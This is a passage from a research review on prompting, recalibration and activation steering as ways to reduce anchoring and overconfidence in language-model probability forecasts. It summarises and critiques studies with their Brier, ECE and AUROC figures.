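The combined prompts were tested on the same questions used to choose their components, which should have biased the results in their favour. Instead, the results suggest that the components' earlier gains were partly luck. Asking for a base rate and asking for step-by-step reasoning had each improved the simple score by 0.016, but together they improved it by only 0.007. The comparison is inexact because the second test added two models.

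The worst result came from a prompt written by experienced human forecasters. It has the model think of two or three related statements, estimate the odds of the event if each were true, and then settle on final odds. Forecasts with this prompt averaged 50%, whereas the six models' averages over all the prompts ranged from 41.5% to 44.8%. The procedure may raise forecasts by focusing the model on conditions that would make the event more likely, without having it estimate how likely those conditions are.

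These two studies are better evidence about general forecasting advice than about resistance to anchors. The requests contained no planted number, so the anchoring warning had no anchor to counteract, and the studies could measure only its side effects. Many of the questions, such as whether an interest rate or a temperature would rise over one week, were also close to coin tosses, for which a forecast near 50% is hard to improve on. All six models are now out of date. Schoenegger and colleagues report that the two reasoning models responded to the prompts much as the others did, but reasoning models have changed a great deal since o1.

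### Are models overconfident about events?

Overconfidence about events varies with the model, the question and the probability.

Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, gave twelve models 464 questions from Metaculus along with summaries of recent news. The models were typically overconfident when they gave high probabilities. Qwen3-32B gave probabilities near 100% to events that happened only half the time. GPT-4.1 was close to calibrated up to about 70%, but above that, events happened much less often than it predicted. Forecasts below 10% were about right. An instruction that moved every forecast toward 50% would therefore have improved the high forecasts but made the low ones worse.

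Lu also asked the models to write a script in which the forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss the outcome on the day the question resolves. With this storytelling prompt, both Claude Sonnet models became severely underconfident, giving about 50% to events that happened 80% of the time. On the main set of 334 questions, the newer Sonnet's Brier score worsened from 0.181 to 0.235, and eleven of the twelve models did worse than when Lu asked them directly. A researcher who measured only whether the prompt reduced confidence might have counted it as a success for the Sonnet models.

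Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, describe a study by Nel (2025) that found leading models systematically overconfident on 300 questions from Kalshi, a prediction market. Most of the models scored worse than they would have by giving the overall frequency of "yes" outcomes as their probability for every question.

Li and colleagues' own results are more favourable. They gave six models 3,000 questions from another prediction market, Polymarket, without any news or market prices. On questions that resolved from the end of June 2025 onward, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, against about 0.216 for always stating the overall frequency. Three of the four had training data that ran past that date, so they may have known some outcomes. A small Qwen model scored 0.234, worse than the constant forecast.

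They also split the Brier score for Claude Opus into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty of the outcomes = 0.012 − 0.034 + 0.215 = 0.193

The calibration error here is an average squared gap, so it isn't comparable with an ECE. A prompt that removed all of this calibration error would lower the score only to 0.181. Any further improvement would require better discrimination.

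Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, tested 23 models on 1,367 Kalshi events, about three-quarters of them in sport. The models received news and current market prices. GPT-5 had an ECE of 0.042, and the weakest models had ECEs of up to about 0.2. The market prices had an ECE of 0.069, so several models were better calibrated than the prices they were given.

Yang and colleagues also found that most models gave more cautious probabilities than the market, especially when the market was almost certain. However, their comparison covers only propositions that turned out to be true, for which a lower probability is always less accurate. The same caution would be more accurate on propositions that the market favoured but that turned out to be false, so the comparison doesn't show that the models are too cautious. Warning such a model about overconfidence could still move its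 probabilities in the wrong direction.

### A warning about optimism

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, tested a warning on a newer model, GPT-5.4. Their benchmark consists of 60 short scenarios, such as a student preparing for an exam. In separate requests, the model estimates the probability that the student passes and the probability that the student does not. Cho and Koshiyama then calculate what they call skew:

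skew = probability of success + probability of failure − 100

They read a positive skew as optimism. By this measure, 14 of 16 models were optimistic, including GPT-5.4 (+10.0). Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) were pessimistic.

Cho and Koshiyama warned GPT-5.4 that "AI systems often exhibit systematic optimism bias" and told it to correct for this. Its mean estimate fell from 49.5 to 46.0. They conclude that the warning removed only about a third of the model's skew.

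That conclusion doesn't follow from the numbers, because it's unclear which questions the mean covers. It can't be the average over both kinds of question, since an average of 49.5 would give a skew of −1 instead of +10. It doesn't match either kind alone, because in an earlier run GPT-5.4 averaged 54.2 for success and 55.5 for failure. If the warning lowered only the probability of success by 3.6 points, the skew fell by 3.6 points, or about a third. If it lowered both probabilities by that much, the skew fell by about 7 points.

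A more basic problem is that skew doesn't separate optimism from a tendency to overrate whatever outcome the question mentions. GPT-5.4 gave failure a slightly higher average probability than success, which most people wouldn't call optimism. Cho and Koshiyama call this pattern "compound overclaim" when they see it in a smaller version of the model. If the warning worked exactly as intended, lowering the probability of success from 54% to 50% and raising that of failure from 55% to 59%, the two would still add up to 109% and the skew would be unchanged. Dividing each probability by the total, as Wang and Stengel-Eskin do with competing answers, would remove the excess without any warning.

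The scenarios are invented and have no outcomes, so a lower estimate can't be scored as better or worse. Information in the scenarios affected estimates much more than advice did. GPT-5.4's estimates differed by 20.5 points between scenarios with one favourable sentence added and those with one unfavourable sentence added, almost six times the effect of the warning. When a scenario stated the relevant base rate, every model gave that figure.

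### When a supplied probability improves a forecast

A prediction market price is an anchor that reflects a great deal of evidence. If a contract that pays $1 when an event happens costs 55 cents, traders collectively put the chance at around 55%.

*Forecasting Future Language* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) measured how much market prices help GPT-5.1 make forecasts. It used 856 Kalshi markets on whether a company would say a particular word in its next earnings call, where executives discuss results with investors. The model forecast each outcome using information from at least seven days before the call.

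| Basis of the forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 with the question only | 0.264 |
| With news and the previous call's transcript | 0.199 |
| With news, transcript and market price | 0.167 |
| The same, told to treat the price as a starting estimate and update it | 0.147 |
| Market price alone, without a model | 0.140 |
| 70% market price, 30% the model's updated forecast | 0.139 |

Showing the model the price improved its score by 0.032, and telling it how to use the price improved the score by another 0.020. If an anchoring warning had made the model disregard the price entirely, the score would have returned to 0.199, its value without the price. Kim and colleagues' most useful instruction was instead to start from the price and move away from it only for a reason.

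Like the Bayesian prompt that did so much harm in Schoenegger and colleagues' test, Kim and colleagues' instruction asks the model to start with a prior probability and revise it. But Kim and colleagues gave the model a prior and documents to revise it with, while Schoenegger and colleagues left the model to come up with its own prior and evidence. This suggests that Bayesian instructions work better when the model has outside information to update on, though that is only a plausible explanation for the different results, because the studies also used different models and questions.

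Even with the best instruction, GPT-5.1's forecasts were slightly less accurate than the market price. The model and the price were on opposite sides of 50% in 70 markets, and the price was closer to the outcome in 42 of them. The model did best when traders were unsure. It was closer in 17 of the 30 disagreements where the price was between 50% and 60%, but in only one of the 14 where the price was above 70%. These samples are small, and 17 of 30 is hardly better than chance.

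Combining the market price with the model's forecast beat the price alone by only 0.001. The 856 markets came from just 70 earnings calls, and what executives talk about affects many of the words at once, so such a small advantage could easily disappear on other calls.

Yang and colleagues also found that prices improve forecasts, on a wider range of events. They had models forecast 100 events with news, prices, both or neither. On average, the models did best with both and worst with neither. Prices without news were almost as good as both, but the quality of the forecasts varied more.

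How much weight a model should give a market price also depends on how far off the event is. In Yang and colleagues' data, several leading models had better Brier scores than the market when the event was far off. Close to the outcome, traders reacted faster to breaking news and the market did better than the models. Over all events, GPT-5 scored 0.184 and the market 0.187, each with a margin of 0.006, so the two were about equally accurate.

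Kim and colleagues chose their 70% weight by comparing different weights on markets whose outcomes they already knew. A user with a single price and no record of past outcomes has to guess the weight.

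## Why are the effects uneven, and do other methods do better?

Debiasing prompts probably have uneven effects because models are more certain about some questions than others, some models are overconfident while others are too cautious, and an instruction can change the probability a model states without making it depend more on whether the answer is right. Most evidence about what happens inside models comes from small open ones. Correcting the stated probabilities with a formula has better support than prompting as a way to reduce overconfidence, but it requires a record of past outcomes and can't undo an anchor that changes from question to question.

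### Certainty and resistance to anchors

Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, tested six open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on 50 factual questions, with and without an irrelevant number. One question asked how old Mahatma Gandhi was when he died, after a sentence about a slot machine stopping on 64 or 79. Owusu and Feldman calculated the probabilities that each model assigned to nine possible ages, rather than having it write an answer.

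They defined certainty as the highest of the nine probabilities when the prompt contained no anchor, and measured the anchor's effect as

change = ½ × sum over the nine answers of |probability with the anchor − probability without it|

When the model's certainty was one standard deviation higher, an anchor moved about 4 percentage points less probability from one answer to another. Once Owusu and Feldman had accounted for certainty, the accuracy of the model's ordinary answer made no reliable difference to the size of this shift. The slot-machine anchor would therefore affect a model's answer about Gandhi's age about as much whether the model was confidently wrong or confidently right.

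Part of this relationship may be arithmetic. Suppose an anchor halves the odds of the model's preferred answer. If the model gave that answer 50%, its probability falls to 33%, a drop of 17 points. If the model gave it 95%, the probability falls to 90.5%, a drop of 4.5 points. The more certain model looks more resistant, although the anchor had the same effect on the odds.

The measure also counts changes away from the anchor. In the models trained to follow instructions, low anchors moved the average answer in the expected direction only 50% to 64% of the time, so some of the measured effect wasn't anchoring.

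A model's certainty could help explain why a prompt works on some questions and not others. There is little anchoring to remove when the model is certain of its answer. A warning doesn't give an uncertain model anything other than the anchor to base its answer on, but asking it to work out its own criteria might.

The finding also suggests that reducing overconfidence could conflict with reducing anchoring. If certainty protects a model from anchors, a prompt that makes the model less certain could leave it more exposed to any number in the request. But Owusu and Feldman didn't measure stated confidence, which a prompt might lower from 95% to 70% while the model still assigns nearly all its token probability to the same answer. Certainty also differs from the probability given in a forecast, because a model can be very certain that the right forecast is 50%. Owusu and Feldman tested no prompts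 and didn't vary certainty experimentally, so it isn't clear that the conflict exists. Researchers could check by measuring the anchoring index with and without a warning about overconfidence.

### Tracing an anchor through a network

A language model processes text in layers, whose components pass lists of numbers, called activations, to later components. Researchers use activation patching to find which components carry an anchor's influence. They run the model on a prompt with the anchor and on a matching prompt without it. They then repeat one run, replacing selected activations with those recorded in the other. If replacing one component's activations in the run with the anchor restores the answer the model gave without it, that component helps carry the anchor's effect.

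*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* applies this idea to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using 100 multiple-choice questions. The matching prompts had a string of Xs in place of the number. Patching each connection separately would have taken too long, so the researchers first estimated how much each one mattered. They then kept the most important connections as they were without the anchor and replaced everything else with activations from the anchored run. If the model still favoured the correct option over the anchor's option as much as usual, the connections they had kept must carry most of the anchor's effect.

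Small sets of connections did much better on this test than small sets of whole components, so the effect doesn't seem to come from a few isolated biased components. About two-thirds of the top 5% of connections were the same for low and high anchors. The important connections came early in the Llama models and later in the Qwen models.

Further training also changed which connections mattered. For low anchors in one Qwen model, the top 5% of connections preserved 92% of the difference between the two runs. Connections chosen using the version trained to follow instructions preserved only 29%. An instruction that weakens an anchor in one model might therefore do little in another, even a closely related one. This is a conjecture, because the study tested no debiasing instructions.

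The anchor was always one of the nine options, so the connections may simply match an option to a number that appeared earlier, rather than distort an estimate. This matching would influence multiple-choice answers, but it might not affect a model that has to produce its own probability.

### Why stated confidence can ignore accuracy

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) used patching to study stated confidence, mainly in two models with 3 billion parameters. The model answered a factual question and then gave its confidence from 0 to 99. The researchers took confident wrong answers, replaced each one in the conversation with the correct answer, and selected the cases where this sharply lowered the model's confidence. They then looked for the connections responsible. Removing the 3,000 most important ones, less than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of the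 model's preference for high confidence numbers over low ones.

These connections seem to respond to whether an answer is the model's own, not to whether it is right, which fits the higher confidence that models state in their own answers. When asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, for example, the model answered "architect", but the correct answer was "politician". In a further test, Zhao and colleagues replaced "architect" with "politician", "political leader", "priest" and "board game". Over many questions, all four kinds of replacement lowered confidence by similar amounts, and the important components were largely the same.

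Correctness may still matter sometimes, since Zhao and colleagues had selected cases in which the correct answer lowered confidence. In other cases the correct answer raised confidence, and the ten most important components were entirely different.

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) tested whether a model's activations contain better information about its accuracy than its stated confidence does. They had models attempt each question 50 times, then fitted a formula to predict the share of correct attempts from the activations just before the model starts to answer. They fitted a second formula to predict stated confidence. On new questions, the first formula accounted for up to 55% of the variation in Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy, and the second for up to 85% of the variation in its stated confidence.

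The weights in each formula define a direction in the space of activations, and moving the activations along it raises the predicted accuracy or confidence. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The similarity between the accuracy and confidence directions was below 0.04 in every layer.

With thousands of activations, two random directions are also nearly perpendicular, so the result is about what chance would produce and isn't evidence that something in the model keeps the two directions apart. Accuracy and confidence can still be related across questions, since a hard problem can change the activations along both directions at once.

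The separation suggests how an instruction could lower confidence without making it more informative. To find how expressed confidence changes the activations, Miao and Ungar asked the model about the same problems with 11 different notes, which varied its stated confidence from low to high while the difficulty of the problems stayed the same. An instruction to be cautious may work in the same way, lowering confidence in right and wrong answers alike. To improve discrimination, the instruction would have to make the model use its information about accuracy when it states its confidence. The model may be able to do this when asked, but extracting the information with a formula fitted to known answers doesn't show that it can.

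Asking the model to solve the problem in the same request seemed to make things worse. In a related comparison, the similarity between the directions reached 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but fell to −0.63 when it also had to solve the problem. Xu and colleagues similarly got better calibration by asking for estimates without answers. Miao and Ungar attribute the drop to interference from the reasoning. But their sample prompt asks for the confidence first, and they recorded the activations before the model had written anything, so the drop must have come from the request to solve the problem rather than from written reasoning.

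These experiments can show that particular components cause an effect in the models tested, but not that much larger commercial models work the same way. Outside researchers usually can't check this because they don't have access to those models' activations.

### Recalibrating the stated probability

Recalibration leaves the prompt and the model alone and adjusts the probability afterwards. Platt scaling does this in three steps.

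1. Convert the stated probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), and take the logarithm.
2. Multiply the result by a number a and add a number b.
3. Convert the new figure back to a probability.

In one formula:

corrected probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = a × log(p / (1 − p)) + b

The values of a and b are usually chosen to make the corrected probabilities for past questions fit the known outcomes as well as possible. If b is 0, setting a below 1 moves probabilities toward 50%, and setting it above 1 moves them away. A positive b raises every probability, and a negative b lowers every one.

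Suppose the record of an overconfident model gives a = 0.5 and b = 0. A stated probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. Halving the logarithm of the odds is the same as taking their square root, so the corrected odds are 2 to 1, or about 67%.

The system in *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) needed the opposite correction. It searches the news, makes ten forecasts for each question and averages them, and the average tended to be too close to 50%. Alur and colleagues used b = 0 and a = √3 (about 1.73), which other researchers had proposed for combining forecasts. This correction turns 60% into 67% and 80% into 92%.

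Alur and colleagues report that the correction improved the Brier score of the averaged forecasts from 0.1140 to 0.1076 on 498 ForecastBench questions. They also give 0.1076 as the score of the full system, which adds a supervisor model that does more research when the ten forecasts disagree. With the supervisor but without the correction, the score was 0.1125. The correction therefore improved the score by about 0.006 if 0.1076 belongs to the averaged forecasts, or about 0.005 if it belongs to the full system.

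Alur and colleagues attribute the caution to training on human feedback, but combining forecasts could also contribute. If some forecasts are above 50% and others below, their average is closer to 50% than a typical individual forecast is. The best value of a for expert human forecasters' combined forecasts was 1.72, almost the same as the value used for the models.

The report also says that changing the prompt did little to reduce the caution. The comparison is fair in that both methods were meant to correct the same system, but the report gives no scores for the prompts.

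Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, had to correct the opposite error, because the models' forecasts were too extreme when asked for directly on 1,614 questions from Metaculus and Polymarket. For Claude Sonnet 4, a version of Platt scaling fitted to earlier questions improved the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.129 and lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.104 to 0.034. AUROC stayed at 0.723 because this scaling, like subtracting a fixed number of points, does not change the order of the forecasts.

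The two systems differ in too many ways to show whether language models are generally underconfident or overconfident. But the contrast helps explain why warnings have uneven effects. A warning about overconfidence pushes a model towards lower confidence even if it is already underconfident, whereas a formula fitted to the model's record can correct either error.

A fitted formula can also fail on new kinds of questions. When Dai and colleagues applied their fitted formula to questions from Kalshi, Qwen3-32B's ECE worsened from 0.097 to 0.148 and its Brier score from 0.238 to 0.251. Their own method, which did better, uses a small language model that reads the question as well as the forecast, so it can correct the same probability differently for different questions. It lowered Qwen3-32B's ECE on Kalshi to 0.059 and raised Sonnet 4's AUROC on the main questions to 0.742, but training it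 required 7,824 resolved questions with records of human forecasts.

### Changing the activations

Activation steering changes a model's activations while it writes its reply. For ten important components, Zhao and colleagues calculated the average difference in activations between the model's own confident wrong answers and the correct answers that replaced them. They then subtracted part of that difference whenever the model stated its confidence. The table compares the resulting ECE with that of Platt scaling on the same models and questions. PopQA and NQOpen are sets of factual questions.

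| Model and questions | No correction | Best steering | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 0.568 | 0.020 | 0.008 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.088 | 0.036 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.176 | 0.074 | 0.026 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, NQOpen | 0.555 | 0.103 | 0.016 |

Platt scaling did better in every row, even though the comparison slightly favours steering. Zhao and colleagues report results for the steering strength that worked best on the full set of questions, but fitted the Platt formula on half the questions and tested it on the other half. They present steering mainly as evidence that they have found components that cause overconfidence, and don't claim that it beats recalibration.

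The shift b was essential here. Temperature scaling, which is the same method without b, left Llama's ECE on PopQA at 0.302. Changing a alone can lower a confidence of 80% to 50%, but no further. A confidence of 50% on every answer, with about 20% of the answers right, would give an ECE of about 0.30.

That also casts doubt on the best steering result. At the steering strength that gave an ECE of 0.020, Llama's Brier score was 0.161. A model that got 20% of its answers right and always stated 20% would score 0.16. Strong steering may therefore have made the model state nearly the same low confidence for every answer. Slightly weaker steering gave a better Brier score, 0.146, but a worse ECE, 0.063.

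Miao and Ungar steer the model by a different amount for each question. Their first formula estimates the model's accuracy from its activations, and they then steer the model toward stating that estimate. They compared this method with SteerConf on maths problems. SteerConf is a prompting method that asks for the model's confidence using a range of cautious and confident wordings, then combines the replies.

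| Model | ECE: plain | ECE: SteerConf | ECE: steering | Brier: plain | Brier: SteerConf | Brier: steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.463 | 0.037 | 0.084 | 0.406 | 0.024 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.243 | 0.033 | 0.159 | 0.201 | 0.021 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.195 | 0.107 | 0.167 | 0.259 | 0.035 |

Steering reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by a factor of 3.4 to 10.6. SteerConf reduced ECE in two of the three models but worsened the Brier score in all three. The Brier scores with steering are unusually low because they compare the model's confidence with its success rate over 50 attempts rather than with a single right or wrong answer.

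Both methods were tested on the same models and problems, but the comparison favoured Miao and Ungar's. They fitted their method to problems with known answers, while SteerConf was given none. The models also appear to be the base versions, which haven't been trained to follow instructions, and this would put a prompt method like SteerConf at a disadvantage. The study doesn't include Platt scaling, or the simpler option of showing users the first formula's estimate of accuracy without steering the model.

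The evidence that steering reduces anchoring is weaker. *CogBias* tests both prompts and steering on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, but combines anchoring with three other judgement biases. Prompts meant to reduce these biases made them slightly worse on average. Steering cut the share of biased responses by 28%, but the researchers measured the effects of prompts and steering differently, so the figures aren't comparable. Steering also lowered Qwen's average score on 25 other tests by 19 percentage points.

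Steering in random directions also reduced bias in both models, and the directions based on biased and unbiased prompts did only 1.6% better. Disturbing a model's activations might make it respond less to everything in the request, including the anchor, which would look like a reduction in bias.

The methods also differ in the access and data they need. A prompt requires only the ability to edit the request. Recalibration works on closed commercial models, but the user needs a record of the model's probabilities and the outcomes, or must borrow a fixed value, as Alur and colleagues did. Both steering methods for confidence need known answers and access to the model's activations, and companies rarely give customers that access.

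### What recalibration cannot repair

Platt scaling always gives the same output for the same input, so it can't correct an error that affects only some questions. Suppose a model would ordinarily give one event a 10% chance and another a 25% chance. The prompt about the first event includes a suggested figure of 70%, which raises the model's answer to 25%. The prompt about the second includes no suggested figure. Platt scaling receives 25% both times, so it can't lower the first answer to 10% and leave the second at 25%.

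A fitted formula could remove much of the shift if every request contained the same irrelevant number, or anchor, and the model always moved the same fraction of the way toward it. In practice anchors vary, and Owusu and Feldman's results suggest that their influence also depends on how certain the model is about each question. A formula could take the anchor as a second input, but someone would have to identify the anchor in every request and collect outcomes for questions with many different anchors.
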